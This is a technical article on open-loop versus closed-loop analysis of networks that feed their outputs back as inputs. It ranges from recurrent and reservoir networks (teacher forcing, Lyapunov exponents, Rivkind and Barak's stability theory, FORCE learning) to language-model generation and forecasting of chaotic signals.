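# Closed-loop and open-loop analysis of networks whose outputs become their own inputs

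## One network run on recorded inputs and on its own outputs

Closed-loop and open-loop analysis are two ways of studying a neural network that can use its own output as its next input. In an open-loop run, the experimenter fixes the inputs in advance, usually from a recording, so the network's outputs don't affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop run, also called free running, each output becomes the next input, and the network receives no further outside input. The terms come from control engineering, where a heater on a timer runs open loop and a heater with a thermostat runs closed loop.

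Some recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a running memory of it, feed their output back in as input. Language models like those behind ChatGPT also do this, writing text a piece at a time and reading what they have written so far before adding the next piece. In both kinds of network, the internal activity traces a path over time, called a trajectory. The inputs may drive this trajectory, the network may generate it by itself, or both can be true. Analyzing the same trajectory with the loop open and with the loop closed may lead to different conclusions about its stability.

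### Hidden states, tokens and the loop

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next, called its hidden vector or hidden state. At each step it computes a new hidden vector from the old one and the current input, then computes an output from the new vector. In *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, a draft undergraduate textbook, Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026) define a dynamical system by a time index, a space of possible states and a rule that updates the state. They call a system autonomous when the rule does not change with time, so the present state determines the rest of the trajectory. A recurrent network fed from a recording is not autonomous, because its next state also depends on the recorded input. It becomes autonomous when its output is fed back as its input.

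A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026), a review that writes out the whole generation process in equations, gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through many layers. In its attention layers, each position draws on the positions before it. The result is a hidden state for every position, usually thousands of numbers long. From the hidden state at the last position, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and begins again. This process, called autoregressive generation,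 is the language model's form of free running.

### Teacher forcing

Early in training, a network's outputs are mostly wrong, so if they were fed back as inputs, every later step would start from a mistake. Teacher forcing avoids this by supplying the recorded correct sequence as input at every step. Williams and Zipser (1989) named the technique in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, where they derived a method that trains a recurrent network as it runs. They said the technique was already used often in the field. They defined it as replacing a unit's actual output with the teacher's signal in later computation whenever such a signal exists, a definition quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*

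Language models train in the same way. The model predicts the second token of a recorded sentence from the first, the third from the recorded first and second, and so on. No prediction depends on another prediction, so the computer can work on all positions at once. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) borrows terms from control engineering, calling teacher forcing open loop and generation closed loop. Teacher forcing is one kind of open-loop run, but an experimenter can also supply noise, or text that the same model produced earlier.

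Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, complain that people often conflate generation with teacher forcing, and they define the two side by side. In generation, the model samples each token given the prompt and the tokens it has generated so far. In teacher-forced training, it scores each token given the prompt and the true tokens so far. One equation joins them. For a prompt p and a response r of L tokens,

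P(r | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(r_L | p, r₁ … r_{L−1}).

The left side is the probability that the free-running model writes exactly this response, and every factor on the right comes from an open-loop pass over the response. An open-loop pass over a given text therefore yields the exact probability that the model would have produced that text. It leaves out all the other texts the model might have produced, and these soon take up most of the probability. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that with an error rate of 0.01 per token, the chance of at least one wrong token within 200 is already about 0.86. Their figure covers departures from one reference answer. It doesn't measure how far a run strays after the departure or whether it comes back, which requires following a disturbance around the loop.

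### A network with one unit

The smallest network in which the difference appears has a single unit. Its hidden state is one number, h, and

h(t+1) = a·h(t) + b·u(t),  y(t) = c·h(t),

where u is the input and y the output. The constant a sets how much of the old state survives a step, b how strongly the input acts, and c how strongly the state shows up in the output. Take a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0.6.

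When the loop is closed, u(t) = y(t), and the two equations reduce to h(t+1) = (a + bc)·h(t) = 1.1·h(t). Starting from 1, the state runs 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.331, and the outputs run 0.6, 0.66, 0.726. If we then open the loop, restart the state at 1, and supply these recorded outputs as inputs, the state follows the same trajectory. The first step gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.6 = 1.1, and the next gives 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.66 = 1.21.

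The two runs differ only when something disturbs them. If 0.01 is added to the starting state, the inputs in the open-loop run stay the same, so only the term a·h carries the disturbance forward, and the disturbance halves at every step. In the closed-loop run, the disturbance also changes the output, which is fed back as input, and the disturbance grows by a tenth at every step.

| Step | Undisturbed state (both runs) | Disturbance, recorded inputs | Disturbance, own outputs |
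|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.00001 | 0.026 |

Someone who tests this unit on the recording by disturbing only its state will correctly find it stable on those inputs, but will miss how a change in the input affects the output and then returns as input when the loop is closed. An experimenter can measure this effect with the loop still open by raising every input by a small fixed amount and waiting. The output rises by 0.6 of that amount, then by a further 0.3, then 0.15, and settles at 1.2 times the change. This ratio is the loop gain. Because it exceeds 1 here, a disturbance keeps growing once the loop is closed. Open-loop measurements can therefore reveal the instability if the experimenter disturbs the input.

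### Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents

A real network has many units and is nonlinear, so describing it requires a Jacobian matrix rather than a single factor like 0.5 or 1.1. Each entry of the Jacobian is a derivative that gives how much a small change in one component of the state changes one component of the next state. In a nonlinear network these derivatives depend on the current state, so each point of the trajectory needs its own Jacobian.

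*Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, 2026) describes the standard way to compute Lyapunov exponents from the Jacobians along a trajectory. The method multiplies the Jacobians in order, measures how much the product stretches or shrinks small displacements in each direction, and divides the logarithm of that factor by the elapsed time. As the time grows, these values converge to the Lyapunov exponents, one for each dimension of the state. A tiny ball of starting states turns into an ellipsoid, and the exponents are the rates at which its axes lengthen or shorten. Almost any displacement has some component along the fastest-growing axis, so the largest exponent eventually determines how two nearby trajectories separate (if it is positive) or merge (if it is negative).

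For the one-unit network, the exponent is the logarithm of the factor, about −0.69 per step on recorded inputs and about +0.095 with the loop closed. The first is a conditional Lyapunov exponent, meaning that the disturbed and undisturbed copies of the network receive identical inputs. With the loop closed, the unit's state grows without limit, so the unit is not chaotic even though its exponent is positive. Chaos requires activity to stay bounded while nearby trajectories keep separating, which can happen in a network like Clark's, whose units saturate.

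Papers report both kinds of exponent, so it helps to check which kind a given paper uses. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) interprets the largest exponent in the usual way, with a positive value indicating chaos, a negative value indicating convergence to a fixed point or a cycle, and a value near zero indicating the border between them. It computes the exponents while the network receives supplied input sequences, so they are conditional. The network in Clark's paper has no outside input, so its exponents describe an autonomous system. A network can have a negative conditional exponent and a positive exponent in free running, as the single-unit example shows.

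### Input-driven and self-generated

A trajectory is input-driven when the input history alone determines it, because runs that receive the same inputs converge even from different starting states. It is self-generated when, after the start, the network uses its own outputs as inputs and receives none from outside.

The test for an input-driven trajectory is the echo state property, which comes from work on reservoir networks. These are recurrent networks with fixed random internal connections, where training changes only the output weights. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) defines the property using two copies of one network. If the copies start in any two states and receive the same inputs, the distance between their states must shrink towards zero. A second formulation, treated as equivalent, requires the state at any moment to be a function of past inputs only. *Ensemble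 Reservoir Computing for Physical Systems* (2026) finds that the two can differ. For example, suppose a system's state at time t is the current input multiplied by cos t, plus a remnant of the starting value that dies away. Two copies of this system converge, but their state depends on the time as well as the inputs. This is a fair objection for physical devices whose properties drift. It has less force for a trained network with frozen weights, because the update rule is the same at every step.

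The single unit passes the test. If it receives the recorded outputs but starts at 0 instead of 1, the gap between its state and the recorded one shrinks from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, until the two are practically equal. In free running, the unit produced the recorded trajectory from its first value with no outside input. The trajectory is therefore both input-driven, because different starting states converge to it under the same inputs, and self-generated, because the network produced those inputs. If the free-running unit starts at 0, it stays there, because it never receives the inputs that would have drawn it onto the other trajectory.

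### What counts as the state

This analysis requires identifying the network's state, which is everything the next step depends on. In a recurrent network, the state is the hidden vector. When the network runs on its own outputs, the fed-back output adds no information to the state, because the network computes that output from the hidden vector.

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer has no single vector that it passes from step to step. One pass over a text produces a last-layer hidden state for each position, which depends only on the tokens up to that position (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). If the prompt counts as input, two copies of a transformer have no other starting condition that could differ, so their hidden states are input-driven by construction. Observing that a transformer's hidden states follow its tokens therefore reveals nothing about the particular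 model. For a recurrent network, it takes an experiment to find out whether the hidden states follow the inputs, and they may not. In transformers, the hidden states also seem to determine the tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* relies on a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions which the language model GPT-2 meets, no two different texts give the same set of hidden states.

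In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) conclude that the tokens are the state in a transformer. They describe generation as a repeated function that computes a token from the sequence, appends it, and starts afresh with the longer sequence. Nothing else carries over between steps. They compare this to a person in a room with a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can read the board and add one word before each reset. The person has to write down anything they want to keep, though a visitor might not understand what they wrote.

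Krishnamurthy instead treats the key-value cache as the state. Practical systems use this cache to store the intermediate results that the attention layers need, so they do not recompute everything for each new token. Krishnamurthy chooses the cache because its present contents and the chosen token together determine the next cache. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because, as Levy and colleagues point out, the cache carries no information beyond what a pass over the tokens would recompute.

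Altering numbers in the cache may put the model in a condition that no text would produce, while changing a word keeps it in conditions that it could meet in use. The effect of a changed word need not fade the way the disturbance did in the single unit on recorded inputs. The word stays in the context, where every later step can draw on it, until it falls outside the stretch of text the model can take in, which Krishnamurthy puts at around 100,000 tokens. Experiments would have to determine whether its influence grows or shrinks in the meantime.

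### Replay

In replay, a researcher records what a network generates in free running, then passes the recording through the same network to read its hidden states. The recorded text is enough to recover these states because the tokens determine them. Anderson (2026) used replay in *The Geometry of Thought* to study chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes, and then reads, before its answer. The study used two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on problems from law, science, mathematics and programming. In the procedure, which Anderson calls "generate-then-extract", the model first wrote up to 512 tokens by greedy decoding. A single teacher-forced pass over the prompt and completion then returned the final-layer hidden state at every position. The trajectory started at the state for the last token of the prompt, and each generated token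 added one point.

A replay reproduces the states of the free run, up to rounding, but without the feedback. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) found in *The Illusion of Equivalence* that in 16-bit arithmetic, even rounding can change which tokens a model goes on to generate. In general, open-loop and closed-loop runs can differ both in the sequences they visit and in what follows a disturbance. Replay removes only the first difference.

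Studies that compare teacher forcing on recorded data with free running change both the loop and the input sequence, and the sequences can differ greatly. Lamb and colleagues compared the two modes in a recurrent network that synthesised voices. By step 500, the hidden states from the two modes lay in clearly separate regions, with a mean distance of 22.8 between them. Professor forcing, a training method that pushes the two modes to resemble each other, cut the distance to 16.4. This distance reflects how far the generated sequences had strayed from the recorded ones, rather than a property of the modes themselves, because the network received real recordings in one mode and its own samples in the other. If Lamb and colleagues had replayed the samples with the loop open, the hidden states would have matched the free-running ones.

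A replay does show the shape of the hidden state's path. Anderson measured the angle between each movement of the hidden state and the next, and found an average cosine of about −0.4 in all four subjects and at both model sizes. Anderson interprets this as an oscillation built into transformers. That seems too strong, because points drawn independently from a single distribution would score about −0.5, since a jump away from the centre tends to precede a jump back. The figure also does not show whether the model would return to its path after a disturbance, because nothing disturbed the text between writing and reading.

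### The single pass and the loop

Cleo Nardo (2023) used this gap to criticise research on language models in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, a LessWrong forum post. "Static GPT" is the function that maps a prompt to probabilities for the next token. "Dynamic GPT" is the system that results from sampling that function repeatedly, each time adding the new token at the end and dropping the oldest from the front. A single pass performs a bounded amount of computation, whereas Nardo considers the loop practically a general-purpose computer. Researchers might understand the single pass completely and still be unable to predict the loop, because simple rules can produce very complex behaviour. Nardo draws an analogy with the chess program Stockfish, whose play depends entirely on the processor it runs on, even though studying the processor may be a poor way to understand its chess.

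No experiment supports this, and some forum replies were sceptical. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the internals of language models, asked where models drop old tokens in practice, given how much text newer ones could hold. Another commenter, cfoster0, found interesting intuitions mixed with strained analogies and restatements of known material.

The central point does not depend on the dropped tokens, however, because even for the very simple single unit, a test of its state on recorded inputs gets the stability of the loop wrong. Levy and colleagues lean the same way on computing power. They say that a model's depth limits what it can do in one pass, and they cite theoretical results, for specific constructions, in which writing tokens and reading them back extends that limit. The criticism does not apply to complete knowledge of the single step, since anyone who knows a, b and c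 can derive the behaviour of the loop in one line of algebra. Nobody has such a derivation for a transformer with billions of weights, so studying its behaviour in the loop requires running it.

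## A random recurrent network trained to hold a constant output

For some large recurrent networks, theorists can predict from the open loop what will happen when the loop closes. Rivkind and Barak (2015) did this in *Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* for reservoir networks trained to hold a constant output. Some of these networks hold the value only while an experimenter supplies it as feedback, and move away from it once they receive their own output instead.

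### The network and Jaeger's broken loop

Each of the network's N units has an activation, and the N activations together form the state x. A function φ converts each activation into a firing rate. The usual choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and +1. The output z is a weighted sum of the firing rates r. The network runs in continuous time, so its equation gives the speed at which the state changes:

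dx/dt = −x + W·r + w_FB·z,  z = w_out·r.

The term −x makes every activation decay if nothing sustains it. W holds the fixed random connections between units, and g sets their strength. The vector w_FB holds the fixed random weights that feed the output back to every unit. Training changes only the output weights, w_out. The full equation has another term for outside input, which Rivkind and Barak set to zero in their derivation.

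It is hard to choose the output weights directly, because the firing rates depend on the fed-back output and the output depends on the weights. Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, got round this with teacher forcing. In Rivkind and Barak's version, the target value A takes the place of the output on the feedback line:

dx/dt = −x + W·r + w_FB·A.

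The network settles into a steady state with firing rates r̄, and linear regression finds output weights for which w_out·r̄ = A. With a single target, this is one equation in N unknowns. Its smallest solution is w_out = A·r̄ / (r̄·r̄), so each unit's output weight is proportional to its firing rate. The experimenter then removes the clamp and feeds the real output back. Because the output in this state equals A, the state is also a fixed point of the closed loop, so the network stays there unless disturbed.

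Jaeger reasoned that, for the internal units, fed-back output is "just another kind of input". Rivkind and Barak do not call the clamped signal an input, and explain in a footnote that it often stands in for feedback. Their wording is safer when analyzing stability, because an outside input is unaffected by the network, whereas the feedback that replaces the clamped signal after training will respond to every disturbance.

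The method also requires the clamped network to reach the same state from any starting point. Rivkind and Barak call this fading memory, and it corresponds to the echo state property. Near the steady state, it requires ρ, which is g times the root-mean-square slope of φ across the units, to be below 1. Large tanh networks with g above 1 are chaotic on their own. Under a clamp, a strong enough signal can bring ρ below 1 by pushing many units onto the flat parts of φ, so that the input determines the network's state.

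### Stable with the clamp, unstable without it

The Jacobians of the two systems differ by one term. For small disturbances around the steady state they are

loop open: −I + W·R′
loop closed: −I + (W + w_FB·w_outᵀ)·R′,

where I is the identity matrix and R′ holds the slope of φ at each unit's activation. The eigenvalues of a Jacobian are the rates at which particular patterns of disturbance grow or shrink. In continuous time a fixed point is stable if all of them have negative real parts, and unstable if any has a positive one. The extra term describes the route from the state to the output and back, which the clamp cuts. Regression fixes the output's value in one state but leaves open how the output moves when the state moves, so training can produce a term that pushes an eigenvalue above zero.

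Jaeger had already met this problem while teaching a 400-unit network to play "The House of the Rising Sun", coded as a repeating sequence of 48 numbers. With the melody clamped onto the feedback line, the training error was about 2 × 10⁻³¹, which is zero to machine precision. When the network ran freely on its own output, it played the melody correctly for a while and then fell into a different pattern. The network's states had repeated every 48 steps while the melody was clamped, so the regression had only 48 distinct equations for 400 weights. Many sets of weights therefore fit perfectly, and the software returned one of them whether or not it was stable.

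To fix this, Jaeger added random noise of up to 0.001 to the clamped signal during training. The training error rose to about 10⁻⁹, but the network now settled into the melody even from a rough start. The network trained without noise had failed in closed loop despite its lower open-loop error. Jaeger had no rigorous explanation, but his intuition was that the noisy states lead the regression to weights that counteract small deviations.

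### From the loop gain to the closed-loop eigenvalue

To predict stability before closing the loop, Rivkind and Barak add a small oscillation of frequency ω to the clamped value A and calculate the output's response. The ratio of the output oscillation to the input oscillation, G_OL(ω), is the loop gain. It was a single number, 1.2, for the one-unit network, but here it is a complex number at each frequency that gives both the size and the delay of the response.

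Now suppose the loop is closed and a small disturbance d enters on the feedback line. The units receive d plus the change in the output, δz, so δz = G_OL·(d + δz). Solving for δz gives G_CL·d, where

G_CL = G_OL / (1 − G_OL).

The remaining step is to calculate G_OL for a random network. Rivkind and Barak use mean-field theory, which replaces the recurrent signal reaching each unit with a random number from a bell curve, and chooses the width of the curve to agree with the activity that results. For one target they obtain

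G_OL(ω) = Aβ₀ / (1 − β₁ + iω).

Both β₀ and β₁ are averages over the units. Roughly, β₀ measures how strongly the feedback line itself moves the output, and β₁ how far the random connections sustain the change. Putting this expression into the formula for G_CL gives a denominator of 1 − β₁ − Aβ₀ + iω, and so a closed-loop eigenvalue of

λ = −(1 − Aβ₀ − β₁).

Two invented networks show the effect. They have the same β₁ and differ only in Aβ₀. Time is measured in multiples of the time constant with which an isolated unit's activation decays.

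| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Aβ₀ | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Loop gain for a steady change | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| Eigenvalue, loop open | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Eigenvalue, loop closed | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Disturbance after 10 time units, loop open | 0.0003 of its first size | 0.0003 of its first size |
| Disturbance after 10 time units, loop closed | 0.007 of its first size | 2.7 times its first size |

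As with the one-unit network, moving the clamped value and measuring the output would distinguish these two, but disturbing only the state under the clamp would not. For a single target, a loop gain below 1 for a steady change is necessary and sufficient for stability.

Engineers use a graphical version of this test, the Nyquist criterion. They plot G_OL in the complex plane for every frequency and check whether the curve encircles a critical point. For one target, the curve is a circle through zero and the steady gain. The critical point must be +1 on the real axis, because G_CL becomes infinite where G_OL equals 1. Rivkind and Barak print it as 0+1i, apparently by mistake.

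### Sigmoid and rectified units

When the averages are written out, the sign of λ depends on how φ(x) compares with x·φ′(x) across the units. Geometrically, φ(x)/x is the slope of the line from the origin to a point on the curve of φ, and φ′(x) is the slope of the curve at that point. The regression scales the output weights to the full size of the firing rates, and so to the line from the origin, but a small disturbance moves along the curve.

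At an activation of 1, the line from the origin to the tanh curve has a slope of 0.76, while the curve has a slope of 0.42. Disturbances therefore shrink as they pass around the feedback loop. Rivkind and Barak conclude that a network of tanh units, or of other S-shaped units centred on the origin, is always stable when it has one target and fading memory.

A thresholded rectified unit outputs zero up to a threshold and rises linearly above it. With a threshold of 0.1 and an activation of 1, the line from the origin to the unit's response has a slope of 0.9, while the response itself has a slope of 1, so disturbances return larger. Networks of such units are always unstable under this training, however well the regression fits. For saturating units with only positive firing rates, Rivkind and Barak found both stable and unstable cases.

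They checked the theory against simulated networks of 3,000 units. The three single-target examples, all with a target of 1, were two tanh networks, with g at 0.5 and 1.5, and one network of rectified units, with g at 1.1. For each, they compared the predicted eigenvalues and loop gain with those of the simulated network, and plotted how the output and ten randomly chosen units responded to a brief kick. They considered the gain the better check because the predicted eigenvalue can be hidden among the thousands that come from the random connections. The simulated gain rippled around the predicted curve, with smaller ripples in larger networks. These examples support the derivation but don't measure how often training succeeds.

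The kicks also showed that the output and the internal state can recover at very different speeds. The output has a settling time of −1/λ. The internal activity has one of 1/(1 − ρ), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, the edge of chaos. The output settled before the internal units in the tanh network with g = 1.5, but after them in the one with g = 0.5. A steady output is therefore weak evidence that the whole state has returned to its path.

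### Several targets and moving targets

A network can also learn several output values, each with its own fixed point. The regression must fit all of them with one set of weights, which makes the loop gain around each point more complicated. With M targets, closing the loop moves M eigenvalues, and some can form complex pairs, which produce oscillations. Rivkind and Barak trained a tanh network with g at 1.0 on the targets 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Near 0.5, the output moved away from the target in growing oscillations, even though the loop gain for a steady change was below 1. The experimenter therefore has to check the gain at every frequency when there are several targets.

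With g reduced to 0.9, the fixed points at 0.5 and 1.5 were both stable. Rivkind and Barak fed the same random noise into the network at each fixed point. Around 0.5, the network responded most strongly at one frequency, but its response around 1.5 had no such peak. The weights and input were identical, so the difference came from the network's state.

In *Quality of internal representation shapes learning performance in feedback neural networks*, Susman, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) applied the same two steps, clamping and then closing the loop, to networks that had to produce a sine wave. With each of three training methods, the error was lowest at an intermediate frequency, which fell as the random connections became stronger. For a simplified linear network, they calculated a resonance frequency of √(1 − g²), which is 0.87 at g = 0.5 and 0.44 at g = 0.9. The units of the clamped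 network are least synchronised at this frequency, and they predicted that the closed loop would withstand noise best near it.

### States the clamp does not reach

Rivkind and Barak's formula covers only small disturbances around the target. A larger one can take the network to a state that never occurs under the clamp, such as the target state with the sign of every activation reversed. Because tanh is symmetric, this reversal turns one solution of the network's equation into another when there is no outside input. A network that stably holds an output of 1 will therefore hold −1 just as stably, even without being trained to.

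Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2018), in *A geometrical analysis of global stability in trained feedback networks*, looked for steady outputs in tanh networks that also receive a constant external input. They replaced the trained output weights with a simplified version that keeps only the parts aligned with the feedback and input weights. Their calculation is approximate near the target, where Rivkind and Barak's is exact, but it makes it possible to find every steady output the network can have. In simulations with 3,000 units, networks trained on large targets had a second stable state at the wrong output, so whether they reached the target depended on where they started.

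With an outside input, the rule that tanh networks with one target are stable also has exceptions. When the input weights overlapped strongly with the feedback weights, regression produced unstable fixed points for some small negative targets. The reason is clearest in the extreme case where the two sets of weights are parallel, because the clamped feedback then exactly cancels the outside input at one negative target. A network with weak random connections falls silent under that clamp, leaving no firing rates from which to build an output. In a parallel network with stronger connections (g = 1.1), some targets were stable, but the network reached them only from starting states very close to the clamped one.

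Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic point out that a better set of weights exists whenever the overlap is incomplete. If the output weights line up with the part of the outside input that the feedback weights don't share, the network's only steady state is at the target, and it is stable. Ordinary regression doesn't find these weights because it fits the output only in the clamped state. With these weights, the output depends on the outside input much as it would in a network without feedback, so it is less self-generated.

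### Fixed-point analysis with and without the feedback path

The fixed points of a trained network often have no known formula. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a numerical method for finding them. For a network with dynamics dx/dt = F(x), they define q(x) = ½|F(x)|², which is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state moves slowly. They minimise q from many starting states along the network's usual trajectories, then calculate the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each point they find. This method can also find unstable fixed points, which running the network until it settles would miss.

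One of Sussillo and Barak's examples was a 1,000-unit network with three outputs, all fed back. Each output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input line, so the network needed eight memories. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and held the memories. Most of the others were saddles, which attract the state from every direction but one. As they increased the size of an input pulse, the state came closer to a saddle and finally crossed to another memory.

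This picture depends on including the feedback path in F and in its Jacobian. Training changed only the output weights, so without that path F describes the untrained random network, which has none of the memories. Clamping the feedback at the outputs for one memory would keep that memory's state as a fixed point, but if the clamped network has fading memory, the other seven memories and all the saddles would disappear. The eigenvalues would also be the open-loop ones. For Network 2 in the table, the clamped Jacobian gives −0.8 for a point that the network actually leaves at a rate of +0.1. Sussillo and Barak's general formula for the Jacobian has a single matrix for the recurrent connections, which in a network like this one must also include the feedback.

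Analysts must also decide whether to include outside inputs in a network's equation. Sussillo and Barak left the brief pulses out of the memory network's equation because they wanted to know what the network does between pulses. Another of their networks produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. They kept that input in the equation, and the fixed points they found did not exist without it.

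### Training with the loop closed

A clamp hides the instability during training as well as in analysis. Sussillo and Abbott (2009), in *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks*, avoided this problem with FORCE learning, which Sussillo and Barak later used to train the memory network above. FORCE learning feeds the network's real output back from the start of training. At short intervals, the algorithm compares the output with the target and corrects the output weights, so strongly that the error is small after the first correction and stays small. Training continues until the weights no longer need correcting. The small remaining errors travel round the loop, so the instabilities appear during training and the algorithm can correct them.

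To compare this with clamping, Sussillo and Abbott trained networks to produce a sum of four sine waves, using feedback that mixed the target with the real output. Most networks were stable after training only if the target made up less than 15% of the mixture, and the error was lowest when the mixture contained no target. After training with a full clamp, a typical unstable network matched the target briefly and then diverged from it. Adding noise to the clamped feedback raised the success rate to about half, but the errors were larger than with FORCE learning. Noise had worked every time for Jaeger's melody, but Sussillo and Abbott's networks were chaotic before training and had a different task, so it is hard to say why the results differed.

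FORCE learning fails if the fed-back signal is too weak to suppress the chaos, as happened with a low-amplitude sine wave. A later paper on training recurrent networks, *full-FORCE*, notes that changing the weights of one output can alter the effective connections only in a very restricted way, by adding a single product of feedback and output weights. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found that FORCE learning reached stable solutions where ordinary regression did not, provided the input and feedback weights were not parallel. When they were parallel, FORCE learning often failed on the same small negative targets.

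In *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Vaidya (2026) follows a slower kind of closed-loop training from beginning to end. The network starts out chaotic, and its output grows gradually from zero towards a constant target. At g = 1.3, the chaos stops once the feedback to a typical unit reaches about 0.2. The learning rate affects when this happens, but not the level of feedback required. The transition occurs at ρ = 1, the same as Rivkind and Barak's limit for a clamped network. The constant signal that suppresses the chaos is the network's own output, whereas in Jaeger's method an experimenter supplies it.

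## A recurrent network that listens to a chaotic signal and then generates it

The networks in the previous section had to hold a constant or repeat a pattern, so any lasting departure from the target counted as failure. That standard doesn't work for a chaotic signal, because chaos multiplies small errors and even a nearly perfect copy of the source soon follows a different path. Researchers instead ask whether the network forecasts the signal for a short time, and whether its output afterwards keeps the right long-run statistics, called the climate. A network can forecast well and still get the climate wrong, and Lu, Hunt and Ott (2018) explained why in *Attractor Reconstruction by Machine Learning*.

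Their test signal came from the Lorenz system, a set of three equations from 1963 that is the standard example of chaos:

dx/dt = 10(y − x),  dy/dt = 28x − y − xz,  dz/dt = xy − 8z/3.

Its trajectories settle onto an attractor with two lobes, circling one lobe and then switching to the other at irregular times. The Lyapunov exponents are about 0.91, 0 and −14.6 per unit of time. Small errors along the attractor therefore grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1.1 time units (the Lyapunov time), while displacements off the attractor vanish very quickly.

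### Listening and predicting

Let s(t) be the state of the source and u(t) = h(s(t)) the measurements that a researcher takes of it. In the stage that Lu and colleagues call listening, the measurements drive a reservoir network in open loop:

r(t+1) = f[r(t), u(t)].

Training then fits a readout ψ̂ to the recorded states, usually by linear regression, so that ψ̂(r(t)) ≈ u(t). The state r(t) depends only on inputs up to the previous step, so the readout is a forecast one step ahead. To predict further, the researcher closes the loop by putting the readout in the place of the measurement:

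r̂(t+1) = f[r̂(t), ψ̂(r̂(t))].

The update rule f is the same in both equations. Before each forecast, the network receives a stretch of the real signal, which sets its starting state. In *Effective models and predictability of chaotic multiscale systems via machine learning*, Borra, Vulpiani and Cencini (2020) tracked the error as a 500-unit network switched from receiving a signal to generating it. The signal came from the slower of two coupled Lorenz systems. Averaged over 10,000 starts, the one-step error fell exponentially while the network received the real signal, then levelled off. When they closed the loop, the gap between the forecast and the real signal began to grow. They note that the method needs a kind of stability that nobody can guarantee in general once the loop is closed.

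### The state as a function of the source

Lu and colleagues assume that the listening network contracts, so that for some number k below 1, applying the same input to any two states shrinks the distance between them to less than k times its previous value. After t steps, less than kᵗ of the original distance remains. The network therefore has the echo state property, which means that the input history alone determines its state.

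If the source is deterministic and its rule can also be run backwards, its present state determines its whole past, including every measurement the network has received. The network's state then becomes a function of the source's present state, r(t) ≈ φ(s(t)). When φ is continuous, this relation is called generalized synchronization. It is "generalized" because the two systems can differ in kind and size, such as a system of three equations and a network of 2,000 units.

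For most networks nobody can write φ down, but Saqib and Padoan (2026), in *The internal model principle in reservoir computing*, give a three-unit network simple enough for it. The source is a point moving round a circle, with coordinates w₁ = cos t and w₂ = −sin t, and the network receives only w₁. Each unit follows dxᵢ/dt = −aᵢxᵢ + u, with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 2 and a₃ = 3. Whatever their starting values, the units approach

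x₁ = (w₁ − w₂)/2,  x₂ = (2w₁ − w₂)/5,  x₃ = (3w₁ − w₂)/10.

The state contains w₂, which was never an input, because the units retain some of the recent history of w₁. The source has only two coordinates, so all these states lie on a plane in the three-dimensional state space.

The conditional Lyapunov exponents measure how fast the effect of a listening network's starting state decays, and generalized synchronization is stable only if all of them are negative. In the three-unit network they are −1, −2 and −3, so its listening trajectory is input-driven in the strict sense.

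Researchers can check for this before any training by driving two copies of a network with the same signal. Erofeev, Nadiga and Timofeyev (2026), in *Using Echo-State Networks to Reproduce Rare Events in Chaotic Systems*, tested 200-unit networks this way on a chaotic model of four competing species. They started one copy at zero and the other at small random values, and the two had merged by step 20. Platt, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting Using Reservoir Computing*, recommend the test for discarding bad settings with little computation, since a network that fails it is almost certainly untrainable. Passing is weaker evidence, because with a linear readout only a small subset of the settings that passed went on to forecast well.

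### The four conditions

Lu and colleagues argue that four conditions together are enough for the network to forecast well and reproduce the source's climate. A is the source's attractor, and φ(A) is the set of network states that correspond to it.

1. While listening, the network reaches generalized synchronization with the source.
2. The function φ is one-to-one, or at least preserves enough information to recover the measurements.
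3. Training finds a readout that does recover them, to a good approximation.
4. The set φ(A), which attracts the network's state during listening, also attracts it when the loop is closed.

To see why the first three give short forecasts, suppose the readout is exact and the network starts on φ(A). The readout then equals the true measurement, so the network receives the same input as it would from the source and moves to the same next state, which is again on φ(A). The same holds at every later step, so the closed loop would reproduce the source's future exactly. A real readout is slightly wrong at every step, and chaos enlarges the errors, which limits a good forecast to several Lyapunov times.

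This argument covers only states on φ(A). During listening, the real signal keeps pulling the state back to this set. After the loop closes, that pull is gone, and the network's own feedback determines whether a displaced state returns. That feedback depends on the readout's values off φ(A), where training had little or no data.

The three-unit network shows how much freedom this leaves. Both of these readouts equal w₁ everywhere on the plane, so both have zero training error:

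y = −5x₂ + 10x₃  and  y = 1.3x₁ − 11.5x₂ + 16.5x₃.

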